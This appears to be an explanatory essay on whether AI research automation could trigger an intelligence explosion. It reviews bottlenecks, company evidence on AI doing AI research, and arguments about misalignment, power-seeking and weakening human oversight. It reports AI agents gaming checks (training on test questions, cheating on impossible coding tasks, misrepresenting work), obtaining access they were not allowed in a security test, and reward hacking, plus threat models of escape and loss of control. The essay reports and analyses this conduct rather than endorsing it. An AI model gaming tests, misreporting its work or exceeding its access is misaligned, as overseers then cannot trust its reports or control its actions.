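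Experiments also compete with other uses of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and eight co-authors, lists compute for running automated researchers and compute for training new systems as separate possible bottlenecks. A company that uses more of its chips to run automated researchers has fewer left to test their ideas.

### Data and slow feedback

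Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having a model attempt many problems, checking its answers with a program, and training it on its successes.

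AI research is much like those fields, because an AI agent can change a training method and soon measure whether models learn faster. The economist Alex Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software with drugs and chips, where testing needs physical processes. Almost every stage of software development takes place on a computer, and AI can go through the whole cycle thousands of times. A shortage of data therefore seems less likely to stop the loop than to limit what it produces.

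In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes that restriction the main objection to a sudden arrival of superintelligence. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack practice material for most things. The internet is full of computer code, which is the work itself, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. A model that has read every strategy guide to the board game Dominion learns to write plausible advice about it, which is a different skill from winning. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this, because many tasks have no examples.

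Reed argues that simulations would not solve the problem either. Automated researchers in a data centre would need a test of whether their latest system had become better at a skill such as running a company. They would then optimise for the test score, which may rise without the skill improving. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Reed points out that even in programming, where automatic grading should work best, the software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Simulations also cannot supply information that does not exist until somebody acts, such as how customers will respond to a new product. Reed concludes that most abilities will improve only as companies use AI across the economy and collect the results, which takes years.

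In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers a similar objection by pointing out that learning methods apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many fields. GPT-6 still can't do the job of Patel's video editor, but it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

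Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared the datasets and model designs that researchers used from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first and longest stage of a model's training) than better designs did. This supports Reed less than it seems to, because the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers can improve both without expertise in any other field, so automated ones presumably could too.

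Patel's examples show that one method can work in many fields, but developers in those fields had data or checkable answers to use it on. The examples don't show that the method would teach a system to negotiate a ceasefire. The central disagreement is whether automated researchers could build a system that learns new tasks on the job as quickly as people do. Such a system could be deployed without most of the skills it needed and learn them afterwards. Patel proposes measuring progress partly by how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, which a company could test without any contact with the wider economy. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good general learner from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. If Reed is right, premise 2 could hold and premise 3 fail, with an explosion in programming and AI research and much slower progress elsewhere. That would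 be only partly reassuring, because escaping from a company's computers is largely a programming problem.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of the work while people must do the other 10 as before. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speed-up. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, a 9.2-fold speed-up. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 days of human work would remain, so the total speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

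Amdahl's law caps the overall speed-up at 1 divided by the share of the work that nobody can speed up. A 5% share allows at most a 20-fold speed-up, and a 1% share at most a 100-fold one. Acceleration can continue as long as that share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better software lets the same chips do more research and lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. The strength of the second effect is μ, which means that when software improves by 1%, the human-only share of tasks falls by μ%.

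Combining this with Amdahl's law gives a rough threshold. Once AI does its own part in almost no time, the pace of research is inversely proportional to the human-only share, and so proportional to S^μ. In the standard model, research labour then grows as S^μ instead of S, and progress accelerates only if μ × r is above 1. With r at 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency must cut the human-only share by at least 37%, for instance from 10% to 6.3%. With r at 1.2, the cut must be at least 44%. An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough under full automation, but not if some human work remains and its share shrinks slowly.

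Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their model, progress in one research sector, such as chips, makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors caused growth to reach a singularity within six years.

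This finding applies to software, hardware and the economy together, so it supports a broader and slower process than a software intelligence explosion. It also gives a condition without showing that the real world meets it. Chan and colleagues, who include two of the paper's four authors, concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

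### Long training runs and work that must wait

Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. As Ord showed with generation times, a fixed delay like this rules out a vertical asymptote but still lets growth accelerate.

Developers also have ways to shorten the wait. They can keep improving the same model after its main training, as they already do, and put off the next long run. They can also use more efficient training methods to finish the run sooner, but each new system is then a smaller improvement on the last. If training became four times as efficient, a company could keep a three-month run at the same length and use four times as much effective compute, or halve it to six weeks and use twice as much. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

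Training runs are one example of a wider problem, which is that some steps have to be done in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a team of engineers trying to cut a robot factory's production costs. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. The standard model has no such limit, even with billions of researchers.

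Trammell proposes that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. Some of these limits come from experiments, since many computations need the results of earlier ones. Others come from coordination, since a million automated researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating one another's plans and can combine their results. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

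Automated researchers have advantages too. New copies start with everything the others know, without years of education, and they can exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Further gains would then depend on research into coordination. If that research keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual models are right. If it lags somewhat, the explosion still happens but more slowly. If it lags badly, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable, but hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit on how many can work together rises. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents stop helping.

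### Naam's measurement of the loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) considers the strength of the whole self-improvement loop rather than looking for one decisive bottleneck. Naam estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, this estimate puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2. A 10% improvement in AI would then lead to a further 1% to 2%, which would lead to another 0.1% to 0.4%, and the total would level off at about 11% to 12.5%, a "fizzle" in Yudkowsky's terms.

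Naam's data include METR's measure of task length, OpenAI's figures on its own research, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. As the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) summarizes it in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam concludes that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that the overall rate of progress shows no sign yet of rising. Naam expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the last, and faster progress to take exponentially more compute and money. Smith also describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has in fact accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more.

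The loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress even if each improvement takes more research effort than the last. In the standard model with r at 1.5, progress accelerates although each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research effort as the one before. A graph of research effort per unit of progress would look much the same if r were slightly below 1, where the loop is too weak, so rising effort alone can't distinguish the two cases.

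Naam's graph may also plot the wrong quantities. A point on a benchmark index doesn't always add the same amount of research capacity. Suppose that every ten points take ten times the resources but also make a system worth ten times as many researchers. Research capacity then grows in proportion to resources, even though a graph of points against resources flattens out and seems to show steeply diminishing returns. The other axis, total spending, covers chips and training runs as well as research labour, whereas the standard model describes what more labour would achieve with the same chips.

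Whether researchers find an acceleration has already depended on the measure they use. Using Anthropic's internal capability index, METR found that the company's progress accelerated in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Smith cautions that the underlying data are not public, so judging the report takes a lot of guesswork. An acceleration partly due to AI would contradict Naam's claim that none is visible, but it wouldn't show that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

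A self-improvement loop should also look weak while people still do much of the work, whether or not it later becomes strong. By Amdahl's law, AI that can speed up only half of the research can at most double the pace. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but add that newer systems are probably approaching it. The two sides disagree mostly about the trend, and Naam allows for error here, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

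### Preventing an explosion or only delaying it

A bottleneck prevents an intelligence explosion if it stays in place, or eases too slowly, while AI software improves. For example, if 10% of the work always required humans, the tenfold speed-up from AI instantly taking over the other 90% would fade quickly. If ideas got harder to find at about the rate Chan and colleagues assume, software would become ten times as efficient in about six months, compared with 15 months at today's pace. By then, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would have slowed progress to today's pace. The burst would have brought progress forward by about nine months, well short of compressing years into months. To sustain the tenfold pace, the supply of researchers or chips would also have to grow much faster.

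A need for near-frontier experiments would also prevent a software intelligence explosion, unless researchers got steadily better at learning from smaller ones. Long training runs are more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it, since progress can accelerate between one run and the next. The coordination limits Trammell describes could prevent or delay one. Physical and computational limits would end an explosion early if they were close to today's technology. The shortage of real-world data Reed describes would largely confine an explosion to programming and research, and other abilities would take years to catch up.

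Limits on compute apply in full only while the number and quality of chips stay fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, in which AI improves chip technology and speeds up chip production. These would start more gradually than the software loop but could still become very fast. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgments based on qualitative arguments, and chip production, which has the highest estimate, depends on building factories. If the estimates are roughly right, a shortage of compute for experiments would be more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than prevent it. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly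 AI could help design and build more chips.

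## How much of AI research do AI systems do now?

As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and run many of the experiments. People still choose most of the research questions and decide which results to believe. Premise 1, that AI systems come to do most AI research, therefore so far holds for only some parts of the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's classification to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results, and communicating them. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave their AI agents more work of every kind. In January they used agents mainly for code, and later they also relied on them heavily to solve technical problems and monitor training runs. High-level planning remained a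 tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

### What the companies report

According to Anthropic, its Claude family of AI models was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, though it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic data that Chan and colleagues cite. For most of the work, people still supervise the AI closely or do the job themselves.

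Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, if nothing else changed. Any larger gain has to come from the other 74%, where AI helps people who remain in charge.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) compares this answer with a figure of about two from its own research and urges caution about both. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that its small sample, coarse questions and framing made the results little use as evidence of risk.

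Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

OpenAI found that until June 2026, the agents in its research organization ran for less time in total than the people there worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, when its records begin.

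This evidence doesn't show that agents do three-quarters of OpenAI's research, because an agent that spends eight hours failing adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes every task whose outcome was unclear, and an AI system classified the tasks. Anthropic similarly uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded.

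AI also changes which tasks get done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would have done without AI. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month, and AI adds 300 that were never worth anyone's time. AI now does three-quarters of the tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before. AI's share of the work can therefore rise much faster than the pace of research.

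Meanwhile, the slow parts of the work take up more of people's time. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Claude also reviews code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website if it had checked every change. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

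### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

AI systems do best at research when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what the code does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely in a real training run, but Mythos Preview's lead over the researcher on this task is large.

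Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whose choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64%  of the time.

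In all of those moments, the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model's judgment equals a researcher's. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that made every decision would improve many of the weaker choices but also replace many good ones with worse ones. The rising score is evidence that AI could give researchers useful second opinions, but running the research would take more than that.

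Tests from outside the companies point the same way. PostTrainBench, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published in 2026, tests AI agents on one complete stage of building a model. After its first long stage of training, a language model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions or following instructions, so developers train it further. The benchmark gives an AI agent a small model that has completed only the first stage, a target test such as a set of mathematics problems, one high-end chip and ten hours. The agent has to find or generate its own training data, choose a training method and carry it out without human help.

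Scores rose from about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025) to 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 (released the following February). The developers' own general-purpose versions of the same small models averaged 51%. The developers had the advantage of far more than ten hours and one chip, but they had to make a model that was good at everything, while an agent only had to train one for a single test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

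Even a perfect score would only show that AI can apply methods people already know. METR warns that most benchmarks of this kind use textbook problems, and that agents could solve many of them without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use.

There is less evidence that AI can invent new methods. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. However, one accepted workshop paper is weak evidence that AI can improve on the methods of the leading companies.

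Current systems also fail at some ordinary research work. GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in.

AI may not need much originality to do most of the work of developing AI. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come along only every few years, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This argument is plausible for engineering but weaker for research, because someone still has to choose which of many small changes deserve scarce computing power, and the models' judgment is less reliable on those choices.

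### Has AI already made AI progress faster?

If AI does a lot of useful research, progress should be speeding up. The most thorough attempt to find out whether it is is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees.

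The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), including the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

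METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and that share matters more for premise 1 than the acceleration itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Outsiders can't check METR's guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

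Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), has two steps.

Capability depends on both software and training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress. For example, if each used to contribute half of all progress, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double.

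Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates that AI must have made researchers' work four to nine times faster. The figure today may be about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

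The second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If labour and experiments were strong complements, extra labour alone could not have tripled software progress, so METR's result would mean that something else had grown too.

Growth in research compute is an obvious possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both triple, progress triples, but tripling labour alone would raise it only 1.8-fold. Counting the growth in research compute this way brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The speed-up from compute is real, but Anthropic has to keep paying for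 it, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth in compute.

A change in training methods could also explain the faster progress, without any automated research. In 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when the company started training them to reason step by step, though agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist therefore asks why anyone should think this was more than the same change in training a year later. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a sudden jump in capability and a rate of improvement two to three times as fast, so a new training method can evidently have an effect this large.

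METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then, and its reasons are among the redacted parts. A better training method would move a company's scores onto a steeper line, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should make the line curve upwards. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which is happening.

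### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a longer record that does not depend on benchmarks. It shows pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss at that point is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average over the whole text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity.

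*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, a year of progress at the old pace would raise that to about 51%, and a year at the new pace would raise it to about 58%.

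This is surprising because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute than the last, so one would expect the line to flatten. But the steeper part covers less than a year and only a few models.

The break could also come from work that people did earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than it had used for pretraining. On this account, the company solved its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and trained several larger models in quick succession. A stall followed by a catch-up would produce a sharp break in the curve even if AI had contributed nothing.

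gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat, and that seems right. It accounts for the timing of the break, which a gradual rise in AI assistance does not. It also makes a prediction: once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips, the fall in loss should slow down again. If loss keeps falling this fast through 2027 without an unusual increase in compute, the catch-up explanation will be in trouble. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does expect a burst of advances in training methods with AI's help, but as something that could begin in 2027.

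Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company could therefore make rapid progress that does not appear in its loss curve, and a sudden fall in loss need not improve its models' research ability to the same degree.

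### What would show that the loop sustains itself

AI progress currently depends on people, who pick the problems and reject bad results, and on investors, who pay for more chips every year. AI self-improvement would sustain itself if each generation could improve the next by at least as much as its predecessor had improved it, with no growth in staff or computing power.

A one-time speed-up fades as researchers reach the harder ideas sooner, so faster progress alone doesn't show a loop that at least partly feeds itself. Cotra notes that AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at double the old pace. If Anthropic kept up its current pace for several years while its staff and computing power grew no faster than before, that would be good evidence of such a loop, but METR has observed only one year.

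The most familiar figures will be of little help in measuring how much AI research AI systems do. The share of code written by AI can't exceed 100%, and at Anthropic it is already close to that. The number of hours that agents work has no such limit, but it depends largely on how much a company is willing to spend.

The time software takes to double in efficiency would be a more informative measure, if companies reported it along with their research staff and computing power. Each doubling should take less time than the last if the loop is accelerating. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, which is much too wide to show a small change from one doubling to the next, so the trend would become clear only after several doublings.

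Testing whether AI can invent better methods could give an earlier answer. Anthropic's test of training speed starts from the same code every time, so a new model can score higher by finding more of the same easy gains. A test of the self-improvement loop has to start from the best known method, where the easy gains are gone, and measure whether AI can improve it as much as human researchers do with the same chips. If AI made larger gains than the researchers on a range of methods, that would be much stronger evidence for premise 1 than any share of code written by AI. If each generation then improved on its predecessor's methods by a growing margin, that would directly support premise 2 as well.

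Such a test needs a steady supply of methods that have not yet reached the models' training data, and the companies hold most of these. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient. Companies now choose what to publish. METR examined possible bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw none that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

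## Why might self-improving AI stop following human instructions?

A more capable AI system is better at whatever it does, which can include following instructions. For example, a stronger coding system misreads fewer requests and breaks fewer things by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and adds that a capable AI need not seek power or resist people who try to stop it. For premise 4 to hold, some systems must also pursue something their developers did not intend, and people must fail to correct them in time.

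### Goals learned in training

Misalignment can arise in training because developers reward the wrong thing, as when a coding system tampers with its tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Misalignment can also arise when the reward is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. An agent that practised opening chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

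Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that such failures grow into catastrophes. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Many well-known examples come from very simple systems, whereas a language model is trained on enough text to interpret what people mean. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

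That is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a machine that understands an instruction and does something else, because GPT-4o only described what it would do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7, which can presumably explain what is wrong with cheating, tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Cheating on a test is still very different from taking control of the world. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, says a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Even if that is true, a further argument is needed to show why wrong goals in general would lead to a loss of human control.

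### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Whatever its task, a machine can't finish it after someone switches the machine off. Computing power, money and freedom from interference also help with almost any task. Bostrom's list of such goals, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats, is self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI system doesn't need malice to pursue these goals, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes conflict with people simply to AI systems trying to achieve their goals.

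The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such takeover. But the systems involved could not have taken over those resources, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that systems with that ability would behave well.

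Thorstad distinguishes three claims that share the same name. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger one is that agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. The argument about catastrophe depends on this strongest claim. Thorstad observes that money is useful for many purposes, but that most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things as well.

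Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing in 2021. They picture an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward, and define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the part of that reward it gets for being in s now. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the states might carry. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states.

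Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor with nine rooms, and must stay forever wherever it ends up. Shutdown is then one of ten final states. If each is equally likely to carry the highest reward, there is a nine in ten chance that the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad replies by adding a third door, which leads to a place called Dreamland, where the agent can only move among 990 harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same count, the best final state now lies in Dreamland 99% of the time, and developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The count also describes goals picked at random, which is not how developers pick them.

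The objection shows that the theorem fails as a forecast, but it doesn't remove the incentive, which is clear without a theorem. *The Veto Variable* makes roughly this distinction. It describes a philosopher's analysis that finds no better than even odds of an agent acting to preserve itself, and concedes that knowing an agent has an incentive of unknown strength isn't enough to predict what it will do.

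*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the thesis that they will, but argues that it may predict little, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI office assistant that grabbed a few extra servers would gain little and would probably be caught, while a system far ahead of everyone else might gain almost everything. Greater capability therefore raises what a system could gain by acting on bad goals, though it doesn't give the system those goals. In this way, premise 3 makes premise 4 more likely.

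### Does AI have any drive to survive?

Machines may lack what makes people and animals fight for survival, as Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A thirsty animal travels far to find water because natural selection eliminated the animals that didn't. A river does nothing about running dry, and neither does a language model when the electricity fails. Data centre staff keep the power on, and the power supply plays no part in the model's decisions.

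On this view, the desire to dominate comes from a long history of competition for food, mates and rank, which AI systems don't share. Their developers and users have selected them for usefulness, which makes them submissive and often too eager to please. Heylighen worries that chatbots encourage users' delusions and that AI may not apply human values sensibly, but not that machines will want to enslave people.

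The instrumental convergence argument was meant to work without such a drive, since a system can have a reason to keep running simply because its task is unfinished. Heylighen answers with the frame problem, which is that the possible consequences of a real-world action multiply too quickly for any computer to evaluate them all. No machine could therefore find the best of all plans for, say, making paperclips. This rules out the perfect maximizer of some thought experiments, but a system can infer that shutdown would end its task, or that internet access would help, without an exhaustive search. In a security test that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI's agents obtained access they were not supposed to have.

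Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that competition among AI systems would probably favour undesirable traits such as selfishness. But the traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting. As long as people choose which systems to keep, selection favours usefulness to people, which supports Heylighen's reassurance. In a self-improvement loop, AI systems would make more and more of those choices, using automated scores. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that if developers revise an automated judge using outputs it has already selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots. Heylighen's reassurance is therefore weaker for the systems that premise 1 describes than for today's chatbots.

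### Work that people can no longer check

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) how people could lose the ability to spot and correct an AI's wrong goals. AI companies first hand their AI systems the research itself, then the review of it, and finally the decisions about what to study and what to release. Each step makes commercial sense because, once most of the process is automated, the people still involved slow it down.

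Human oversight weakens as AI improves itself. Other AI systems filter the agents' work, so staff read only a tiny fraction of it. Reviewers have so much to check that they are tempted to approve work unread. Once AI sets the research priorities, people may no longer know which goals it is pursuing or how well it is pursuing them. OpenAI has warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

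Keeping a person formally in charge wouldn't solve this. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares that person to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to such programs, even in a field they know well. People would find it much harder to contradict a superhuman AI about the safety of an even more capable one.

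Sienicki and Sienicki say a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. But they don't think people must read everything or understand every computation. Tight limits on what a system may do, and separate authorization for the most consequential actions, can leave people with fewer decisions and more time for each.

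### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between AI and its overseers as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems at time t to do things that have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens.

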